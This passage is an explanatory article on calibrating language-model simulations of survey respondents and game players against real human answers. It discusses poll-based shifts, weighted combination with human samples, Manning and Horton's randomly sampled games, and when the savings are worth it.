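Hullman and colleagues point to a method by Guerdan and colleagues (2025) that combines a statistical model of how people come to be in the sample with one of how they answer. The estimate is valid if either model is correct. If both leave out something important, such as trust in strangers who ask questions, the estimate can still be biased.

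### Starting from a poll's overall result

A pollster may know what the whole population thinks but have few answers from each group. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested whether the overall result can improve simulations of groups. They used 246 questions from five weekly American polls, conducted in October and November 2026, after the models were trained. The polls reported results for twenty groups defined by traits such as age, party and 2024 vote.

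They express accuracy as a number of respondents. A simulation is worth 100 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 100 people from the group. The table shows the results for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model they tested.

| Basis of the estimate for a group | Worth in respondents from that group |
|---|---|
| Overall poll result, used for every group | 15 |
| Simulation of the group | 27 |
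| Overall poll result plus the simulated gap between the group and everyone | 116 |
| Simulation with the overall poll result in the prompt | 163 |

The third method shifts every group's simulated answers by the model's error for the whole population. This more than quadruples the simulation's worth, because a model that overstates support among all Americans usually overstates it among the young and the old too. The shift makes each group's estimated level of support more accurate but doesn't change the simulated gaps between groups, so this result is consistent with the example of renters and homeowners.

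The remaining error in the third method is therefore the error in the simulated gap between a group's result and the overall result. On a yes-or-no question that splits people 60 to 40, an estimate as accurate as a survey of 116 respondents has a typical error of about 4.5 points. Putting the overall result in the prompt lowers this to about 3.8 points, so the model's estimates of the gaps must also have improved.

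Bang and colleagues also combine the simulation with answers from real members of a group, using a weighted average that counts the simulation as extra respondents. With 25 real people per group, the combined estimate was as accurate as one from 186 real people per group. Prediction-powered inference gives much smaller gains because it measures the model's error from scratch on each new question. Bang and colleagues instead rely on how accurate the model was on other questions. This works better on average, but the estimate will be biased whenever the model does unusually badly on a question, and researchers can't detect this from the result. When they tested the same model on older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its total squared error.

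How well the method works also depends on the population. For whole populations in Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, two survey programmes in Africa and Latin America, the best model provided only as much information as 17 respondents. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for populations that are underrepresented online and for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

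### Scenarios that nobody has tested

A correction can't use human answers to a scenario that no person has faced. But researchers can define a set of scenarios in advance and test a random sample of them, as Manning and Horton did with their new games.

Manning and Horton started from an existing game in which two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for one less than the other gets 20 extra points. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton wrote prompts for players who think different numbers of steps ahead, and looked for the mixture of these players that best matched fewer than 200 human answers from an earlier study.

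Next, they tested the mixture on variants of the game they had not used to build it. This step revealed prompts that had matched the human answers only by coincidence. For example, players based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched people in one variant but not in others.

Manning and Horton varied six features of the game, including the range of numbers and the rule for the bonus, to create 883,320 different games. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the simulated players, which they had built months earlier, assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the special prompts, and 1.48 and 1.38 times as much as two standard economic models did.

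Because the games were a random sample, the confidence intervals for these figures apply to all 883,320, including the ones nobody played. Three people per game were enough, because the precision depends mostly on the number of games. (A small miscalculation made some kinds of game likelier to be drawn than the researchers intended, but their checks suggest that this hardly matters.)

The guarantee covers the average over the set of games, so the simulation may still be badly wrong about a particular game. The test compares two sets of predictions, so it shows which is better but not whether either is good enough to use.

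The same design would work for gaps between groups. A housing ministry could list 400 questions it might ask, draw 40 at random and ask those of large samples of renters and homeowners. Suppose the simulated gap between the two groups is too large by 6 points on average, and the error varies across questions with a standard deviation of 5 points. The ministry could subtract 6 points from the simulated gaps on the other 360 questions and expect a typical remaining error of about 5 points. That would be accurate enough to find questions on which the groups differ by 30 points, but not to study differences of 3 points.

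### Whether the human answers would be enough

Anyone who recruits enough people to estimate a simulation's error could analyse those people's answers alone. Hullman and colleagues raise this objection to calibration themselves. If the human answers are already enough to answer the question, a slightly narrower confidence interval from calibration may not be worth the extra complexity.

The estimator accepts predictions from any source, including an ordinary regression on age, education and party. A language model is useful here only if it predicts people's answers better than such a regression. These studies mostly compare the model with the plain human average, which doesn't show whether it does.

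Jessica Hullman expects the gains to stay modest in fields such as psychology, where people's behaviour is hard for any method to predict. Data from Peng and colleagues support this expectation. Their statistical program, trained on the answers of 650 people, had a correlation below 0.29, and a correlation that low would increase the effective sample by at most 9 percent.

But a small percentage gain can save a lot of money in a large study. According to *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a typical survey response costs several dollars. At 3 dollars each, a 13 percent gain saves about 3,900 dollars in a study of 10,000 people, but only 39 dollars in a study of 100. Hullman and colleagues think the case for calibration is strongest in high-stakes research on a limited budget, such as trials of health interventions, where researchers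 need as much precision as they can get.
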